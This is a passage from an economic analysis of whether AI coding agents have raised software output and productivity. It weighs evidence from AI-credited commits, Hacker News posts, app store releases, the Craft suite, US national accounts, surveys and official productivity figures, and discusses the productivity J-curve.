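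A more direct sign of AI's involvement is the credit line that some tools add to a commit. Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. The count doubled about every 2.8 months, faster than the tools' time horizons did, but it measures how many commits carry a credit line, not how much people's output grew. A developer who switches from uncredited autocomplete to a credited agent adds to the count even if she writes as much as before.

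Programmers are also showing one another more of their projects on the forum Hacker News, in posts labelled "Show HN". In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) writes that he found Judge's question compelling the previous September, but changed his view when another programmer discovered that these posts had more than doubled in a year. Malo and colleagues report an average of 823 posts a month in early 2022 and 3,846 a month in the year to September 2026. Over the same period, their share of all stories on the site rose from 3.3% to 12.9%, so growth of the forum doesn't explain the increase.

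### More apps, but no more use

App stores are closer to the end of the process, because an app appears there only once someone has finished it well enough to publish. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, excluding apps from large platform owners such as Apple and Google. They also recorded how many ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months.

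| Store | New apps a month, before | New apps a month, by spring 2026 | Share with almost no users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | 100,000 | 79%, then 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | 60,000 | small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | 13,000 | 18%, then 31% |

("Almost no users" means fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, or fewer than 100 downloads on Google Play and 10 on Chrome's.)

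The trend differs by store. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling since 2020, when it exceeded 120,000 a month, so its recovery is modest. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before coding agents, perhaps because extensions are small enough for autocomplete to help substantially. Growth on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

Apple's App Store comes closest to showing the flood of new software that Judge looked for. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures, that app releases in the first quarter of 2026 were 60% higher than a year earlier. The surge began around the launch of Claude Opus 4.5. In the Hacker News thread *Maybe the top 15,000 PyPi packages isn't the best way to measure*, a reader quotes the same firm's count of 557,000 new submissions in 2025,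 up 24%. That was the first meaningful increase since 2016, when submissions peaked at a million. The pace in spring 2026, about 1.2 million a year, is only slightly above that peak, which people reached without AI.

Measuring a jump in years of progress is also awkward for new iOS apps, because their number had been roughly flat, and any lasting rise above a flat trend is worth an unlimited number of years. It is more useful to express the rise as a multiple. Monthly releases rose to between two and three times their earlier level over more than a year, which is still a change of slope, though an abrupt one. The count came close to doubling in a year without having doubled over the previous four, so it would come close to failing Christiano's test.

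Early use of new apps did not rise along with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, this total stayed roughly stable on Apple's store and Google Play. It fell quickly on Chrome's store, where it had already been falling. This rules out a wave of hits among the new apps. It also counts against a long tail, in which thousands of niche apps have small audiences that add up to a large one, as seems to have happened with books written with AI on Amazon.

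More apps could benefit people without raising total use if users switched to apps that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues also reject this possibility, because better-suited apps would attract at least a few users, and the share with almost none has risen. But the number of successful apps can grow even when a larger share fail. On Apple's store, the share of apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps rose by 60%, the number that reached ten ratings rose by about 7%, so only about one in forty of the additional apps did so. That supports the researchers' view. On Chrome's store, the share of extensions that reached ten downloads fell from 82% to 69%. If the number of extensions rose by half, the number that reached ten downloads rose by about a quarter. It therefore remains possible that users are switching to browser extensions that suit them better,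 though ten downloads in three months may come mostly from a developer's friends.

The number of games on Steam has also grown without much sign of larger audiences. Steam now gains more than 20,000 games a year, according to Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve's Steam*. A post on the forum of the game engine Godot, *Is building games faster really better?*, used Steam's public listings to show a sharp rise in releases in 2024 and 2025. The rise was concentrated in what Steam's owner calls "limited games", which haven't yet attracted enough players and sales to unlock all of the shop's features. The writer attributes the rise to AI, but releases on Steam had also grown every year from 2019 to 2023.

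Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing users, but can't tell from their data which is right. Developers may be publishing apps before testing and improving them enough for anyone to want them. Or the apps may be as good as ever, but search rankings and recommendations can bring only a limited number to people's attention. Better tools might fix poor quality, but the shortage of attention would remain even if every app were excellent. In either case, the number of releases is a misleading measure of how much software people gain.

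Some measures of use did rise. Malo and colleagues found that downloads of existing packages sped up after February 2025 on both PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript. But automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program, so the increase may reflect more building rather than more people using the results. Malo and colleagues also used data from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, to compare installations of commercial programs with those of free alternatives. AppFlowy, an alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had only 2.4% as many installations. Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, reached 54%, but Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and installations of Postman also rose.

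Three months may be too short for new apps to find users. Most apps that people use every day took years to become popular, and the marketplace data include barely a year of apps built with agents. If use is only delayed, apps published in 2025 should keep gaining users for longer than earlier apps did, but nobody has tested this yet.

### What the counts inflate and what they miss

Spam is the most obvious reason to distrust counts of new software. When Malo and colleagues screened out short-lived packages, the acceleration barely changed for Python and Rust, but the multiplier for Ruby fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Their screens have probably become weaker since 2020, because a second release is less of a sign of serious work now that someone with an agent can publish one for a worthless package in minutes.

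Projects that other people have noticed are harder to fake in large numbers. Among new GitHub repositories with at least ten stars (public bookmarks), the share that their creators described as an open-source alternative to something else rose from 91 to 290 per 100,000. This is evidence that the growth includes more than empty projects, but it doesn't show whether the projects will last. In a small sample of alternatives to well-known products, those created before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors and the newer ones had a median of 4, although the older projects have had much longer to attract contributors.

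The count of AI-credited commits can be too high or too low. It can be too high because copies of a repository repeat the same commit, or because one commit matches more than one tool's signature. It can be too low because developers leave out the credit line or commit an agent's work under their own names. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 5% of public commits carried Claude Code's signature alone by early 2026, and considered this almost certainly an underestimate of AI's involvement. These errors may not cancel out, and they may change from year to year as habits change, so the twentyfold increase shows that use of agents grew very fast but doesn't give the exact rate.

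Changes at the platforms could by themselves produce a bend in the data. GitHub began to offer a free version of Copilot in late 2024, only a couple of months before the date researchers give for the arrival of agents, and says that sign-ups rose sharply at the same time. Google removes far more apps from its store than its competitors do, which makes that series noisy. Malo and colleagues add that interest rates, hiring and the American tax treatment of software development changed during these years.

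Growth accelerated on package registries, GitHub, Apple's store and Hacker News within about a year and a half of one another, which no single platform's policy can explain. A common economic cause could explain the timing, but it would also have to explain why growth was so strong in hobbyists' projects and Rust packages and absent on SourceForge. AI tools are a more natural explanation, since developers on different sites probably adopted them at different rates. However, the evidence is based only on timing, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much of the growth the tools caused.

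People may also be writing more software because demand for AI products has grown, rather than because the tools have made them faster. Gallagher and Dimmendaal's results suggest this for Python, but the effect looks small across GitHub as a whole. GitHub counted 693,867 public repositories created in the year to August 2025 that used a standard toolkit for connecting programs to language models. Developers created more than 230 repositories a minute, or about 120 million in a year, so these projects were well under 1% of the total.

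The most serious gap in these counts is private software, such as a company's internal tools or a script that an accountant asks an agent to write for a single spreadsheet. Agents may even move software out of public view, because a programmer who can have a small tool made to order in an afternoon has less reason to look for a public package or publish her own. The public counts could therefore stay flat while the amount of software grew.

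Malo and colleagues analysed the 2026 developer survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which gives some evidence of what people build privately. Among the 13,338 respondents who described software they had built in-house, small scripts were the most common kind, at 77%, followed by internal tools for a team, at 63%, while 19% said they were replacing software from a paid vendor. The survey doesn't show how much of this work is new or how much people use it. Private software is a good reason to treat the public totals as incomplete, but these figures can't support any particular growth rate.

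### Twelve applications in twelve days

The Craft suite shows that measures of software output can differ widely. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the open-source project ArtCraft created repositories for the suite's twelve applications, each meant to replace a well-known commercial program such as Adobe Photoshop, Microsoft Excel or Autodesk AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues followed the suite for its first twelve days in public. They chose it for its unusual pace, so it shows what is possible rather than typical.

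In those twelve days the suite received 11,760 commits and grew to 2.6 million lines of code in the language Rust, about 220,000 lines a day. It contained 30,928 automatic tests. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Each application came with a file that told agents to work on their own and to consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. (Some of the work is older than the repositories, because the developers imported earlier history into several of them, so the true pace was somewhat slower.)

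The Craft suite had already overcome one possible bottleneck for new apps, which is getting discovered. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or asked for features, 876 submitted pull requests, and the release files had 4.1 million downloads, including automatic updates. The suite would rank as an extraordinary success by lines of code, commits, pull requests or downloads.

Its authors, however, rated nine of the twelve applications as alphas, early versions that still lack features and often fail, and the other three as not yet alphas. Their median rating of readiness for real work was 50%, ranging from 38% for the AutoCAD replacement to 62% for the one aimed at Adobe Illustrator. The applications passed between 47% and 87% of their automatic checks. Press reviewers complained of missing features and heavy memory use, and asked whether the project had written its programs without copying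 protected code.

Producing twelve half-finished replacements for major programs in under two weeks would arguably have been unthinkable a few years earlier, but the other half may not follow soon. Software rarely gets finished at the rate at which people start it, and the suite's older applications had more code than the newer ones but no higher median readiness. The seven that date from 30 September or 1 October averaged 290,000 lines of code, with a median readiness of 49%. The five from 7 October averaged 120,000 lines, with a median of 50%.

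This comparison can't establish that progress had stalled, because the programs differ in difficulty and the ratings are the developers' own guesses. Still, the developers rated the older applications no closer to completion than the newer ones, despite six or seven more days of work and more than twice as much code. Testing whether agents can finish such programs, and not only start them, would require repeating the ratings over several months, preferably with independent users.

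## Whether spending, revenue and productivity have changed course

US companies are spending heavily on AI and software, and AI model developers have grown extremely fast. US productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the 2010s, but the faster growth began before ChatGPT launched and has not picked up further since coding agents arrived in early 2025. None of these figures shows a discontinuity that anyone can trace to coding tools. However, they are a poor measure of software output, because the amount of software can grow without a matching rise in its measured value.

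### Why more software may not mean more measured value

Economic statistics mostly record what people pay. If agents let developers make twice as many programs and competition halves the price, revenue stays the same. Statisticians correct for this by dividing spending by a price index, but the correction works only if the index compares programs of the same quality. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that software prices have so far risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. If the index misses some of that improvement, the corrected figure understates how much software buyers are getting.

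Extra programs may also be worth little. Many new phone apps, for example, add to the number of releases but have almost no users and bring in hardly any revenue.

Some useful software is never sold. Suppose a shop owner used to pay a freelancer $300 for a program that sorts her orders, and now has an agent write it for a few dollars. She gets the same program, but the national accounts record almost $300 less software investment. Malo and colleagues report that the freelance marketplace Fiverr lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year and 15.5% of its marketplace revenue, and that its managers partly blamed AI. Fiverr's freelancers sell many services besides programming, so these figures don't show how often people replace a freelance programmer with an agent.

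### Software investment in the national accounts

The US national accounts divide software investment into packaged, in-house and custom software. Malo and colleagues give the shares for the first two, and custom software makes up the rest.

| Kind of software | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaged, bought ready-made | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom, bought from outside developers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
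| In-house, made by firms for themselves | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The in-house share fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if agents were leading many firms to build what they used to buy. The figure could be misleading, though, because in-house software has no sale price, so statisticians value it by what firms pay their developers. If a firm pays ten developers $2 million a year and agents let them build twice as much, recorded investment is still about $2 million. If the firm instead dismisses five of them and builds as much as before, recorded investment falls by half.

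Even a moderate productivity gain could reverse the trend in the table. If in-house developers had made 30% more software per dollar of pay in 2025 than in 2022, and statisticians had counted the extra software at its old value, the in-house share would have risen to 16.6%. This shows how little we can learn from the recorded fall, but it isn't an estimate of the true share, because developers at software vendors use the same tools.

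The gain may still appear elsewhere in the statistics. If an in-house program helps a warehouse ship more orders per hour, the warehouse's productivity rises, but the figures don't show that software caused the rise.

Total spending on software is growing quickly, though far more slowly than activity on GitHub. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that software investment grew at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. A single quarter can't show whether the trend has changed, and these are first estimates. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because investment was stronger than first estimated.

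### Purchases that companies decided not to make

According to Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation had passed up one or more software purchases, of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents would let it make its own version. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted them by each country's contribution to world GDP.

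This question doesn't distinguish between a company that skipped a $20 add-on and one that rejected a million-dollar system. The answers also don't show how much money vendors lost, what the replacement cost, whether it works, or whether anyone still uses it. Malo and colleagues point out that a company that builds its own tool has to pay for checking, hosting and maintaining it, and for any failures, as well as for writing the code.

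The survey is consistent with the national accounts. If 32% of organisations each gave up purchases worth 2% of their software budgets, and their budgets were similar, total spending would be only about 0.6% lower. The annual accounts also end in 2025, before McKinsey ran its survey. So far software vendors haven't shrunk noticeably. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, close to their peak of 664,300 in November 2022.

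### AI companies' revenue and firms' adoption

Carollo and colleagues find that companies building AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is roughly its total sales. Press reports of individual companies' revenue need more caution, because many give a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If revenue grows by 10% every month for a year, the run rate in December is 60% higher than the company's revenue for that year. Some reports also rely on unnamed sources, and private companies don't have to publish audited accounts that would confirm the figures.

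Even an exact figure would measure spending on coding tools rather than the software made with them. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, spending on Claude Code grew far faster than the number of pull requests, so using the vendor's revenue to measure developers' output would have greatly overestimated how fast that output grew.

Falling prices can cause the opposite error. On Aider, a coding benchmark, Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. A developer who needed only that level of ability could have cut her spending by 97% without producing less. Revenue shows that customers expect the tools to be worth their price, but some are experimenting and may turn out to be wrong.

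Adoption has spread more slowly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries at about the same time, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. The two surveys cover different countries and kinds of respondents, so comparing them doesn't show how fast adoption is growing.

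Many of the firms that use AI don't use it much. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at typical American firms, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, as did the developers in METR's first trial. Time savings may also overstate the effect on output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume workers use all the time they save productively.

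AI companies' revenue can grow rapidly even if most firms buy little or nothing, because a small number of heavy users can multiply their spending. AI companies could therefore keep growing for some time before AI's effects on other industries became visible.

### The official productivity figures

Mutikani (2026), in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reports that labour productivity (output per hour worked) in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, above the 2.8% that economists had forecast. Quarterly figures are volatile, and over the whole year productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

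The table compares that year with other periods. The first figure comes from Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago. The averages since 2007 come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
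| --- | --- |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster this decade than last, but its growth slowed after 2024, just as coding agents were spreading. The Bureau may revise its latest figure upward, because the Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of GDP. If hours don't change, the higher GDP estimate would add about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth for the year, which would still be well below the 2024 figure.

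Syverson dates the faster growth to about mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed. Four years of growth at 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% put productivity 2.8% above its old path, a level it would otherwise have reached just under two years later. This is a modest increase in the growth rate, and American productivity grew even faster from 1995 to 2004.

News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports that British output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% above its 2019 average. The rise since 2019 works out at about 1.2% a year, slightly below Britain's average of 1.3% from 1997 to 2024. Britain's statistics office had just changed how it counts hours, which raised that long-run average from 1.1%.

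American figures are also subject to large revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%. If making software accounted for 2% of an economy's output, and software developers became 30% more productive over three years, total output would rise by about 0.6%, or 0.2 percentage points a year. The effect of a large change in software could therefore be hard to distinguish from revisions. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's guess that even ten times as many programmers would barely raise world output. A larger effect would have to come from other industries using the software.

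### Looking for AI in the figures

Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration in productivity, because it began when AI investment was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates as the pandemic receded. He thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far.

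Imas took the opposite view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to productivity figures convinced him that AI's gains were starting to show. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) explains that it had revised hours worked downwards for 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. This means firms had produced the same amount with less labour than statisticians had thought. AI replacing some work could explain that, but so could many other changes.

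*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compares industries instead. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster in an industry for each extra percentage point of its firms that used AI. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

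The second result is more informative about AI. Technology industries adopted AI early, but their productivity was already growing quickly before it existed, so they would have produced much of the first pattern without it. Syverson compared changes in contributions through 2025 and found a positive relationship with AI adoption, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The relationship more than doubles without retail, where productivity surged despite little use of AI. He warns that leaving out an inconvenient industry puts the result on "thin statistical ice".

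The most suggestive figures come from the information sector, which includes software publishers, data centres, broadcasters and telephone companies. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector had averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so it made about 1.7 years of progress at that rate in one year. FRED Blog says only that this may be an early effect of AI. Some of the growth may come from selling AI services rather than using AI to make other software, and one year of fast growth is not enough to establish a new trend.

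Building data centres can raise measured labour productivity even if nobody uses AI to work faster. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary for investors, argues that this construction adds a lot to output but needs few workers. The effect is smaller than the spending suggests, because GDP excludes imports and American companies import many of their AI chips. Total factor productivity, which removes the contribution of extra equipment, has grown only modestly. Abdelrahman and Foerster (*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, 2026) examined both measures and found no strong evidence yet that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth.

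### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

Computers also seemed to have little effect on productivity at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth later rose in the boom that began in 1995, then fell back after 2004. *Why AI is raising worker productivity* notes that commentators now apply Solow's remark to AI.

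Abdelrahman and Foerster think today's mixed signals resemble the early stages of that boom, which economists recognised only once it was well under way. The precedent makes a delay plausible, but we remember it because the gains eventually came. Mixed signals that lead to nothing are easy to forget, so we can learn little from one success about how often a delay ends in a boom.

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock proposed the productivity J-curve to explain such delays. Companies have to train workers and reorganise before they can benefit fully from a major new technology. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly count it as a cost and don't record what it produces.

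Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. It adopts AI and assigns ten employees to redesign how everyone works. Recorded output falls to 90 units and recorded productivity by 10%, although the ten are creating something of value. A year later the ten return to production, and the 100 employees together make 115 units. Recorded productivity rises by 28%, from 0.9 units per worker to 1.15. If the statistics had included the redesign as output, productivity would have stayed level and then risen by 15%. The recorded figures therefore show a false dip and overstate the later rise.

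Statisticians make a related mistake once the new organisation is in place. The organisation helps produce output, as a machine does, but they don't count it as part of the company's capital. Its contribution therefore shows up in total factor productivity as greater efficiency, which again makes the later growth look too fast.

### What would refute the J-curve

The J-curve makes it difficult to show that AI has had no effect. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth despite broad adoption would not show that AI was failing to raise productivity. He and his co-authors found that the hidden phase can last well beyond a decade. Someone could interpret the slowdown since 2024 as the start of the dip, and would surely interpret an acceleration as the recovery. Used this way, the J-curve fits any path of productivity, so it supports neither a forecast of smooth growth nor a forecast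 of a break.

The hidden-investment explanation becomes testable if its supporters say how much investment is hidden. Measured growth is roughly true growth minus the yearly rise in hidden investment as a share of output. Hiding one percentage point of growth a year for five years would require that share to rise by about five percentage points. If the hidden investment consists of employees' time, that is about one working hour in twenty across the economy. Surveys could check whether people spend that much extra time on training and reorganisation. An increase of one hour in 200 could hide only half a per cent of output.

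The formula also implies that hidden investment lowers measured growth only while its share of output is rising. If companies' spending on reorganisation levelled off as a share of output and measured growth did not recover, the J-curve could not explain the missing gains.

Company records could provide an earlier test. Companies that reorganised around AI first should also recover first, so researchers could compare their productivity with its earlier level and with that of similar companies that waited. If the early adopters had finished reorganising by 2030 and were still no more productive, that would be strong evidence against the J-curve for AI.

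Malo and colleagues set similar deadlines for their warning that customers may replace paid software with tools they build. By 2028, the share of in-house builders who say they are replacing a paid vendor should be higher than the 18.6% in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should be under pressure on prices or revenue. They accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong if agents keep improving but direct measures of replacement stay flat through those dates.
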